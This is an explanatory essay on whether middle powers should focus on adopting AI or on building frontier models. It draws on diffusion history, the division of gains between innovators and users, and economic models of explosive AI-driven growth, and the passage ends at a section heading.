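# How expectations of transformative AI change the case for adoption-first national strategy

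## Adoption, frontier building and the disagreement about AI's future

An adoption-first strategy is a national policy that puts most of a country's effort into using artificial intelligence (AI) across its economy and government, and relies on others to build the most capable systems. The main alternative is frontier building, a national or joint effort to train models that match the best in the world. The better choice for a country depends largely on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. If it spreads the way electricity and computers did, the countries that learn to use it fastest should gain most. If it speeds up economic growth many times over, or lets its first builder dominate everyone else, a country that only uses it could fall permanently behind.

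A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Nearly all come from companies in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or in China, where firms such as DeepSeek are some months behind. According to Winter-Levy and Leicht's essay *The AI Divide* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the two countries together have 90 percent of the world's computing power and 70 percent of its top machine-learning researchers.

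A middle power is a country with substantial wealth and state capacity that hosts no developer of frontier models. Japan, South Korea and Canada fit easily, but other cases are less clear. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) drops the wealth test because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers. It counts a developer as frontier if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold in a Californian law. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fall short of it. Because the frontier moves, a company could cross this fixed threshold and still be well behind. The UK is a middle power on most definitions, though DeepMind was founded there. Google bought the company in 2014, and *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026),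 from the London think tank Chatham House, calls Britain's failure to keep it "a major strategic loss".

### What a middle power can do

A government in this position has five broad options.

- Adopt: buy the use of foreign models, or run freely published ones, and concentrate on getting firms, hospitals and ministries to use them well.
- Build alone: fund a domestic developer until its models match the best.
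- Build jointly: pool money, chips and researchers with other middle powers in a single frontier project.
- Bargain for access: offer the United States or China something it needs, such as chip-making machines or sites for data centres, in return for dependable use of its models.
- Press for limits: use law and diplomacy to constrain what frontier developers may build anywhere.

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue for adoption in *The Race Worth Winning*, saying that the race middle powers can compete in, and even lead, is the one to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies. France and several other countries say they are building frontier AI alone, but Winter-Levy and Leicht judge that their plans fall short in energy, computing power and talent. Joint building is usually compared to Airbus, Europe's answer to the dominant aircraft makers. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie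 Endowment for International Peace, told Tom Reed (2026) that a joint project might cost about $500 billion over four years. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* makes the more modest claim that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, talent and market scale to keep "meaningful technological agency", which is much less than a frontier model. Schwab and colleagues doubt that any middle power acting alone can write treaties that bind the frontier companies, but they think such countries can build the machinery around a treaty.

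The options are less exclusive than a list makes them look. Adoption concerns what a country does with AI, while building and bargaining concern where the AI comes from, so they compete mainly for money, electricity, chips and skilled people. Most real strategies will therefore be mixtures, and what makes one of them adoption-first is where most of the effort goes. The rest may go into hedges. A hedge is a measure that costs something now and reduces the loss if the main strategy's assumptions prove wrong. One example is a fallback model, a domestic or allied model below the frontier that a country keeps so that essential services can continue if it loses foreign access. (Others use "hedging" more narrowly: Winter-Levy and Leicht for courting both great powers at once, Chatham House for mixing suppliers.)

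### Kinds of technology, timelines and takeoff

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, public services and households. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AI can be both general-purpose and transformative, but a general-purpose technology may take decades to have effects that large, or may never have them.

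Timelines are beliefs about how soon transformative AI will arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it; a fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Someone can expect powerful AI soon without expecting a fast takeoff.

A government that waits for human-level AI before starting its own four-year programme will finish in time only if takeoff, the period between AI matching people and far surpassing them, lasts at least four years. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to match people in 2029 and far surpass them fifteen years later, while another expects it to match people in 2045 and far surpass them six months later. The first has the shorter timeline but the slower takeoff. If the first forecaster is right, the programme finishes eleven years before AI far surpasses people. If the second is right, it finishes three and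 a half years after, despite the sixteen extra years of warning.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) combined timelines and takeoff speed in a two-by-two grid, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities. Many people at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of the four combinations, in part because they expected short timelines to make a slow takeoff more likely. A belief about timelines can therefore inform a belief about takeoff speed, but can't replace it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, also treats the two separately. It gives one date for the full automation of coding and another for superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task, and the gap between the dates is a measure of takeoff speed.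 The 2025 version put the automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasters' timelines slightly earlier.

### The two arguments

The case for adopting first runs roughly as follows.

1. AI spreads as earlier general-purpose technologies did, gradually, at a pace that depends on how quickly organisations learn to use it.
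2. A country that does not build frontier models early can buy or copy them later.
3. Most of the gains go to those who use the technology, and only a minor share to those who build it.
4. Therefore a middle power should put most of its effort into adoption.

The case against relying on adoption has the same shape.

1. A lead in AI compounds: being ahead now makes it easier to get further ahead.
2. Whoever controls frontier models can refuse access to them.
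3. The losses of a country that falls behind, or that loses access, are lasting.
4. Therefore adoption alone is unsafe.

Both arguments depend on premises that usually go unstated. The argument for adoption depends on building being expensive enough to crowd out adoption. If frontier models were cheap to train, a country could do both. The argument against relying on adoption depends on there being some affordable measure that would reduce the danger. Without one, "unsafe" describes the country's situation but doesn't guide policy. The two sides disagree about how much to spend on everything other than adoption, but their conclusions do not strictly contradict each other. A government could put most of its effort into adoption and still think adoption alone is unsafe.

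The adoption argument's first premise rests on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate the invention of AI methods from product development and from adoption by firms and people. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so the large economic effects will take decades, and they reject a fast takeoff. They describe all this as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, which matters because a government also has to worry about outcomes on either side of the median.

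The premise about lasting losses uses two further terms. Explosive growth means world output growing about ten times faster than today, or around 30 percent a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent. Such growth could leave a country permanently poorer than the builders. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, which could leave a country at the builders' mercy whatever its income.

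### The "AI divide"

Winter-Levy and Leicht argue most plainly that AI breaks with precedent. They write that in past technological revolutions, countries away from the frontier could gradually adopt the new capabilities and catch up, but that AI "will be different". Their two main reasons match the premises about compounding and access.

Winter-Levy and Leicht describe a compounding cycle in which computing power lets a company train better models, better models attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more computing power. This explains well why late builders stay behind, but it does not show that late users do too. Very few countries can make the most advanced chips, for instance, yet many others have done well out of using them. To extend their argument from builders to whole economies, Winter-Levy and Leicht cite Europe's failure to capture the gains of the internet.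 They think this failure explains much of Europe's decline relative to the United States, but they give no figures for it.

Leicht explained more of the missing mechanism to Reed. A few months' head start hardly matters if AI discovers a better material but the product made from it still takes 24 months to leave the production line. But if machines run the factories and each product's test results feed straight into the next design, the country with the newer model is "always a few months earlier" and might also patent the discoveries first.

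A follower that repeats the leader's path exactly, six months later, is about 1.5 percent poorer than the leader at any moment if annual growth is 3 percent, and about 12 percent poorer if it is 30 percent. The 12 percent gap is serious, but it stays constant. The lead compounds only if growth keeps accelerating, the lag lengthens, or something like a patent stops the follower from repeating the path at all. Leicht presents this compounding as a possibility that depends on how fast the world comes to change, and it is probably best read that way.

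Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that AI capabilities "cannot be stockpiled" as weapons or energy can. Every query to a frontier system runs on machines that a few American companies control and that the US government can restrict. In June 2026, an export order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers (the company gives its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). Miller (2026) reported the end of the limits on 30 June in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Four months before the order, Winter-Levy and Leicht thought a cut-off would do limited damage for the time being, because few hospitals or power grids depended on frontier AI. The more a country follows the adoption argument, which assumes continued access, the more it therefore loses if its access is cut off.

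The point about stockpiling is too strong as a general claim. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. A country can keep a copy indefinitely, but that won't keep the country at the frontier. How much this matters depends on the frontier premium, the gap between the best AI systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Winter-Levy and Leicht write near the end of their essay that every strategy's success depends "above all" on how much frontier capabilities matter compared with second-best ones. This is a large concession, since the essay opens by warning of a trap. They advise middle powers to avoid locking themselves into any single path, and most of all to avoid any path that would rule out importing frontier AI.

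### Shared logic, disputed premises

People who disagree sharply about AI's future agree on much of what would follow if the other side were right. The clearest evidence is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an Asterisk essay that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three co-authors of *AI 2027*, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The essay's central concept is "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it will not be normal if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They also agree that diffusion is generally good.

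The two sides disagree about whether the condition will come true. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's side says the biggest disagreement is over its forecast that some time in the next two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, causing a profound jump in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow work of learning from the real world to hold back any such loop, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn that a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find.

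Among writers on national strategy the overlap is more striking still, because one person has made both arguments. Leicht published *The AI Divide* on 10 February 2026 and *The Race Worth Winning* three days later. In June he told Reed that for anyone convinced that the frontier matters enough, a joint frontier model is "the only realistic play", and that it probably won't happen. There is no contradiction in this. He holds both conditionals and is unsure which premises are true. (His name is on a large part of the literature about middle powers and AI, so agreement among these texts should count for less than agreement among independent authors would.)

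Calling AI "transformative" therefore does not settle what a country should do. Leicht and Ball expect AI to bring the greatest change in human affairs since the industrial revolution, and perhaps a greater change than that, and they recommend adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as both transformative and normal. A country can also depend on a technology that is not transformative. No one would compare the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing advanced chips to an industrial revolution, but no other company can supply them, so a country that loses access to them has a lasting problem.

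The case for relying on adoption depends on whether the frontier builders' lead compounds and whether other countries keep access to their models. If the lead compounds but access holds, a country that adopts well may grow quickly and still fall further behind the builders. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the builders do with their advantage. If the country loses access but the lead does not compound, it suffers a disruption, falls back on older or open models, and recovers. Adoption alone fails badly if the lead compounds and the country also loses access.

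The adoption argument therefore depends more on continued access to AI models than it may appear to. Leicht's *Cut Off* (2026) argues that plans built on good-enough models need important capabilities to stay widely accessible, and his *Import Imperatives* warns against assuming that the usual dynamics of innovation will make frontier AI available everywhere. His *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) names three factors that shape how tightly the great powers hold on to their models: how useful AI is for war compared with commerce, how far the best models stay ahead of widely available ones, and how scarce chips remain. A great power gains by selling AI if its value is mostly commercial, but can more easily withhold it, even from allies, if its value is mostly military.

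## Why adopting first wins if AI spreads like earlier technologies

If the United States and China keep selling access to their best models, adopting first is a good strategy for a middle power as long as three claims are true: national advantage comes more from using a technology widely than from inventing it, AI spreads no faster than institutions can change, and the companies that build AI keep only a small part of its value. History supports all three claims fairly well, but how far that history applies to AI, or to countries that import their AI, is less certain.

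### Inventors and users

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sets out the historical theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks long-run growth depends on how broadly a country spreads general-purpose technologies across its economy, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), Wellisz's review for the International Monetary Fund. Ding argues against the older leading-sectors theory, which holds that a country rises by being first to dominate an important new industry.

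Small productivity gains across the whole economy can add more to national output than a large gain in one new industry. If a new industry makes up 2 percent of the economy and doubles its productivity, output rises by about 2 percent. If the other 98 percent of the economy becomes 5 percent more productive, output rises by nearly 5 percent. Spreading a technology that widely takes decades, so inventing it a year or two before other countries matters little.

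Ding argues that some countries spread technologies faster mainly because of what he calls skill infrastructure. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to particular jobs, and close links between research and industry so that know-how spreads. A government trying to invent a technology first would instead spend its money on a few outstanding scientists and well-funded laboratories.

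His account of the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, illustrates the mechanism. The United States became the most productive economy, although anyone judging by leading sectors would have expected Germany to overtake Britain. German universities led the world in chemistry, ambitious American chemists still went to Germany to train, and German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes.

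Ding attributes much of the American rise to machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal. Once these could cut parts accurately enough, workers no longer had to file each part to fit, and any part would go into any copy of the product. American armouries used this method to make guns, and it spread to sewing machines, then to typewriters and bicycles, and later to cars. All these industries needed people who could set up the machines and adapt them to new products, and the United States trained such people in large numbers. From 1862 the federal government gave states land to pay for colleges that taught engineering. Professional societies and common standards for screws and other parts helped solutions from one industry work in others. Few of these engineers did original science, but there were many of them, spread across many industries.

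The case offers limited guidance to a middle power because American workshops developed much of the technology that American factories adopted. Ding's other main cases, Britain in the first industrial revolution and the United States when it held off Japan in computing, also involve countries that both invented and used the technology. These cases are good evidence that inventing is not enough, but none shows a country overtaking its rivals with technology it had to import. The United States also had a huge home market and cheap raw materials, so it is hard to say how much of its rise was due to its engineers.

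Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China in AI because American computer scientists and AI specialists work throughout the economy. If he is right, the leading builder of AI is also a leading user, and a middle power has no automatic advantage over it.

In *Expanding Diffusion Theory* (2026), a guest article for Mick Ryan's newsletter, Frank Hoffman writes that middle powers rarely start military revolutions but often adopt them successfully, because they have smaller bureaucracies and can watch what others try and pick what suits them. He also quotes the strategist Andrew Krepinevich, who thinks that forces leading the way into a new kind of warfare can gain an enormous advantage, and that those failing to keep pace can suffer badly. Both could be right. A country that lets others go first can still keep pace, but only if it moves quickly once it sees what works.

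### The pace of institutions

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite Ding as an influence, treat diffusion as a broader social process than any one firm's decision to adopt. Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates the stages they describe with an example from legal work. A new language model is an invention, a better research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

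In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion into two parts. People have to learn to use the tools, which is slow but fairly predictable. Organisations and laws also have to change, which is much less predictable because many parties have to agree. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the disadvantages of delay are obvious.

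They also argue that AI often speeds up work that was not the bottleneck. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three for discovery and seven for clinical trials. An AI that made discovery instantaneous would cut the total by only 30 percent. To save more time, a country would have to change how it runs and regulates trials, and a better model won't make those changes.

One objection to this comparison is that AI can do some of the work of adoption itself. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and it might fill a job much as a remote employee would. New companies that rely on AI from the start can also take business from slower ones. The objection seems strong for software and online services, but it is weaker where the law requires a human decision or the work is physical.

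Some of the delay can also be removed easily by changing the product, without waiting for users to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. They offer this as evidence of slow diffusion, but they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

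Narayanan and Kapoor at first thought bias explained the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast. In the guide, published in September 2025, they say they were wrong, because companies now deliver new capabilities to everyone at once, whereas earlier technologies reached people gradually. They think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

The larger change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. In the guide they argued that their framework would hold even then, because the limits on AI's effects lie mostly outside the AI systems. Ten months later, in a talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement arrives. He still doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of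 work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) goes further and makes measuring self-improvement one of four research aims for a new organisation.

The newer wording matters to a government. If institutions will slow down even a self-improving AI, adoption is a reasonable plan whatever happens in the laboratories. If the framework holds only until self-improvement, the plan may fail at some unknown date, and the government needs advance warning. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In their first results, the agents could not, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. The researchers accept that AI has improved rapidly on tasks with checkable answers, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. One early round of testing is weak support for a national strategy that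 might run for twenty years.

The case for adopting first also depends on whether developers can make much more capable AI without first deploying it. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the normal-technology view, asks in its subtitle what would follow if AGI "Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower". In that case, each improvement would have to wait for real-world use, and a country that adopts AI widely would gain experience in its hospitals and factories that developers need. If developers can make progress without that experience, AI's capabilities could far exceed anyone's ability to use them, and the adopting country would have less to bargain with.

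Even some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor accept their forecast for the next decade or so. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, grants that they are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That could well be true, but it gives a middle power no reason to spend less on adoption.

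### Use and output

The United States leads in building AI but not in using it. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 percent in Singapore used generative AI, compared with 28 percent in the United States, which ranked twenty-fourth. South Korea rose seven places in six months, to eighteenth. Microsoft attributed the rise partly to government policy, but also to frontier models getting better at Korean, an improvement that depended mostly on foreign developers.

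AI use varies even more among businesses. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The share was 42 percent in Denmark and about 5 percent in Romania. All these firms could buy much the same models, so something other than access must explain most of the difference.

Headline figures like these count anyone who uses AI, however rarely. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it helped with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, according to Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Even if AI made those hours a quarter more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by less than 1 percent. The share of hours has probably grown a good deal since then, but the 2024 figures still show that many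 people can use AI without using it for much of their work.

AI can also increase activity much more than output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that it raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Writing code was evidently not the main constraint on finished software. Someone still has to test a program and decide whether it is worth releasing, and users have to want it. Programming is also among the easiest kinds of work in which to use AI, so there is little reason to expect hospitals or ministries to do better at first.

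The gap between AI use and its benefits might close as companies reorganise, in which case the countries that reorganise fastest will gain. But some of it may never close, so a country could rank high for AI use and benefit little. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal services, where both sides in a dispute can use AI to produce more documents and neither ends up better off.

### Who keeps the gains

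The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators received about 2.2 percent of the benefit of new technology in American business outside farming in the decades after the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of his work. Nearly all the rest went to consumers and to other firms.

The estimate has two parts. At first an innovator keeps about 7 percent of the gain. Competition and copying then shrink that share by about 20 percent a year, while the gain to society continues. If one counts future years at a discount of about 9 percent a year, the innovator's share of the total is

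0.07 × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percent.

Investors have sometimes expected companies to keep a far larger share of the gains from innovation. Nordhaus imagined that the "new economy" of computing and the internet made up 5 percent of output, and that its productivity growth rose after 1995 from 5 to 15 percent a year. If its companies could keep 90 percent of the resulting gains, their value would rise by about $6 trillion. According to NBER, their value did rise by close to that amount between 1995 and 2000. So investors were paying prices that made sense if these companies could keep about forty times the usual share, and those prices then collapsed.

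A similar mistake is possible with AI, but AI companies might keep more of the value they create than most innovators did. Nordhaus's figure is an average over all kinds of innovation, including many that rivals could copy easily, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Their customers mostly rent the models and pay for each use, so a company can charge a bank more than a student. It can also see which uses are most profitable and offer those services itself.

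Under the same formula, AI suppliers would keep about 19 percent of the total gain if they started with 30 percent and lost only 5 percent of that share each year. Those numbers are illustrative, and competition from open-weight models may well push the suppliers' real share lower. Users would still keep most of the gains, but this is a problem for a middle power because its users' payments go abroad.

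### A worked example

Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. One, the builder, starts using a new AI technology in year 0 and needs 20 years to reach full use. The other, the adopter, starts a year later but needs only 12 years. In both countries, the productivity gain grows steadily until it reaches 10 percent at full use.

| Year | Builder's gain | Adopter's gain |
|---|---|---|
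| 1 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 13 | 6.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% |

The adopter catches up with the builder after two and a half years, and its lead is largest in year 13. Over 20 years, the adopter's extra output totals 130 percent of one year's output, compared with 100 percent for the builder. The result is fairly sensitive to the delay, and the two totals are equal if the adopter starts four years late.

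The adopter's lead is gone by year 20, so in this example adopting quickly makes a country richer sooner but doesn't keep it ahead permanently. The builder falls behind only because it adopts slowly, and the example includes no link between building and slow adoption. If the builder also took only 12 years to adopt, it would be ahead of the adopter until year 13. The example supports putting adoption before building only if a frontier project would take money and engineers away from adoption.

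Payments to the builder can also change which country gains more. Suppose the adopter buys all its AI from the builder country. If suppliers keep 2.2 percent of the adopter's gains, the payments in year 10 are less than 0.2 percent of its output, too little to matter much. If they keep a sixth, both countries end up with a gain of 6.25 percent, and with any larger share the builder is ahead despite its slower adoption. With four such adopters, the builder needs only about 7 percent of each one's gains to catch up.

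### The "deployment race"

Advocates of adoption usually say that middle powers are in a different race from the great powers. Leicht and Ball say that middle powers, unlike the poorest countries, have working economies and bureaucracies for AI to transform. Middle powers also don't have to spend their resources on a contest they would not win.

The most direct statement of the case is *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), which Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. They argue that models "near the front of the pack" are good enough for most purposes, from manufacturing to healthcare, if organisations build them into everyday work on a large scale. They make an exception for some military uses, where a slightly faster model might matter. They also treat safety as part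 of adoption, since people will not accept systems they don't trust.

They propose an agreement between Britain and Canada, which other allies could join later. The two governments would buy AI together and accept common standards, which would give them more bargaining power and their start-ups a larger market. They would also share the work of testing AI systems. A joint fund would back defence systems that are ready for use, and the two militaries would try them out in shared exercises and war games. Canada would raise pay for government engineers, as Britain has, and a new visa would let AI specialists move easily between the two countries.

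The plan is cheap next to the $500 billion that Leicht thinks a joint frontier project might cost. RUSI reports that Canada's entire AI computing strategy is worth £1.1 billion. The plan also fits Ding's theory well, because most of it aims to spread skills and common standards. But McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern admit that both countries have often struggled to turn their strengths into practical use. That is a serious weakness in a plan to win by deployment, because deciding to adopt quickly does not make a country able to do so. None of the agreement's five parts secures the supply of models either, although the essay's case for co-operation opens with a warning against dependence on "hegemons and hyperscalers".

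The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source AI Critical for Middle Powers’ Global Standing* recommends open models as a response to dependence. Guy Ward-Jackson, the underlying paper's lead author, calls national frontier models a "distraction" for most governments, because any such model would fall behind the leaders within months. This is consistent with recommending open models, which are also a few months behind, if his point is that a country shouldn't pay to build a model when it can get an equally good one free. The argument then depends on open models staying close to the frontier.

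### When the argument holds

If AI does spread like earlier general-purpose technologies, adoption-first is the better strategy for a middle power under these conditions:

- The country turns AI use into useful output faster than the builders do. High usage figures alone are not evidence of this.
- It gets new models soon after they appear, compared with the time it needs to absorb them. In the worked example a one-year delay is harmless and a four-year delay cancels the benefit.
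- Suppliers compete hard enough that they keep a modest share of the gains.
- Foreign models, or open ones that are good enough, stay available.
- AI raises output by a limited amount. If it keeps speeding up growth, a delay of the same length costs more every year.
- A frontier project would take money, electricity or skilled people that adoption needs.

A government has most control over the first condition. It can train engineers, change procurement rules and reform slow regulators, all of which would be worth doing under almost any forecast except a very fast takeoff. It has some influence over prices, especially if it buys jointly with other countries. It has very little control over whether foreign governments keep allowing exports or whether AI begins to improve itself.

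## Explosive growth and whether users can fall permanently behind

In the worked example above, AI raises output by 10 percent and then adds nothing more. Some economists think it could instead bring explosive growth, with output rising by around 30 percent a year. A country that uses AI without building it might go through the same growth as the builders after a delay, or it might grow more slowly than they do for as long as the boom lasts.

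### How AI could speed up growth

Doubling the machines in an economy doesn't normally double its output. The number of people to run them stays the same, so each extra machine adds less than the last. That limit goes away if AI and robots can do people's work too, because an economy can use its output to build more machines, which then raise output further.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model the extreme case, in which machines do every task. Output then depends only on the machines:

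Y = AK

Here Y is a year's output, K is the value of all the machines, and A is the output that one dollar's worth of machines produces in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its machines wears out each year, output grows at the rate

g + sA − δ

where g is the growth rate of A itself. As A rises, growth speeds up.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use rough American numbers. They assume that capital is worth 2.5 times annual output, that investment is 20 percent of output and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. A, the annual output per unit of capital, is then 0.4, and capital accumulation alone would give growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent would need an A of about 1.75. So full automation alone is not enough for explosive growth, because the machines also have to be cheap relative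 to what they produce.

AI workers might be cheap enough to cause explosive growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) used an estimate of how much computing a human brain does to price the hardware needed to match it, and got about $15,000 for each AI worker. In their model, an economy with AI workers at that price grows by more than 30 percent a year if it invests at least a fifth of its output, as Western countries often have. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, each AI worker costs $150,000, and the model no longer predicts such growth at 2023 prices. But they also reported that hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall back to $15,000 in a little over eight years. Their estimate also leaves out the cost of robots, which is probably a more serious weakness.

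The loop is stronger if AI also does research. Ideas are getting harder to find, and on the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu use, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25 percent. But that is enough to accelerate growth if doubling the machines doubles output. Doubling machines and research together then multiplies output by 2.5, which is enough to pay for more than another doubling of both. Growth still accelerates if doubling the machines alone raises output by less than that, as long as the increase is more than about 60 percent.

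Economists disagree about how much automating research alone would raise growth. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research alone might not. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that automating research can have a large effect with very little automation elsewhere. Their model has two feedback loops: progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which modeled growth becomes infinite, within six years.

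No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so a singularity in a model means that growth becomes very rapid before something outside the model stops it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers whether the self-improvement loop might break early because AI research still needs people or runs short of computing power or data. Higher output could pay for more computing power and data, but it can't supply more people as easily.

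### Tasks that stay slow

Many economists doubt that growth would accelerate so quickly, because output depends on many tasks at once and making some of them almost free does little for the rest. Aghion and colleagues give the example of computing. The fastest computer of 2016 did more than a hundred billion times as many operations per second as Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943, yet economic growth did not speed up. Essential tasks that were hard to improve, which economists call "weak links", held it back.

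How much the weak links matter depends on the share of tasks that AI takes over, which can be called a, and on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this ease of substitution with a number, σ. At 0 there is no substitution at all, and at 1 or above the bottleneck disappears. Suppose AI does its share of tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. If the workers it replaces then do nothing else, output rises by a factor of

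(1 ÷ (1 − a))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

If those workers and their equipment all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output rises by a further factor of 1 ÷ (1 − a). The results below use Jones and Tonetti's value for σ, 0.3.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if replaced workers do nothing else | Output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
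| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

This explains two results that look contradictory. Jones and Tonetti calculate that doing all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that automating 90 percent of tasks could raise output a hundredfold. The underlying formula is the same, but Erdil and Besiroglu assume that much more of the economy is automated, that everyone can move to other tasks, and that the bottleneck is milder (a σ of 0.5).

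Most of the effect comes from automating the last few percent of tasks, where the evidence is weakest. Erdil and Besiroglu admit they have no good information about how many tasks will resist automation. If a quarter do, and σ is about a third, output rises about eightfold. Spread over thirty years, that is growth of about 7 percent a year, far above today's rate but not explosive.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the American economy year by year, with AI gradually automating research as well as production. To measure the past pace of automation, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". They conclude that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, American businesses would have had 87 percent less productivity growth since then. Spreading machines to more kinds of work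 mattered far more than improving those already in use, which fits Ding's view of earlier technologies.

The forecasts depend on how fast machines improve compared with workers. If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, the historical pace in the private economy, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If the gap everywhere is 9.5 points a year, as it has been in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast forecast starts from growth of 4.2 percent, about double the starting rate in the slow one, so it probably already overstates current growth.

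In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. He also expects AI to be "the most transformative technology of the modern era", according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). So an economist can believe AI will be transformative and still expect little from it for ten or twenty years.

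Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. But the models are closer than that suggests, and differ mainly on speed. Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes once the last weak links are gone, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. The history of tractors and welding robots is weak evidence about how fast this could happen with software that may be able to learn a new job in an afternoon. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, though they warn against much confidence in that figure. Their estimate is consistent with very little happening before 2050.

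### Growth so far

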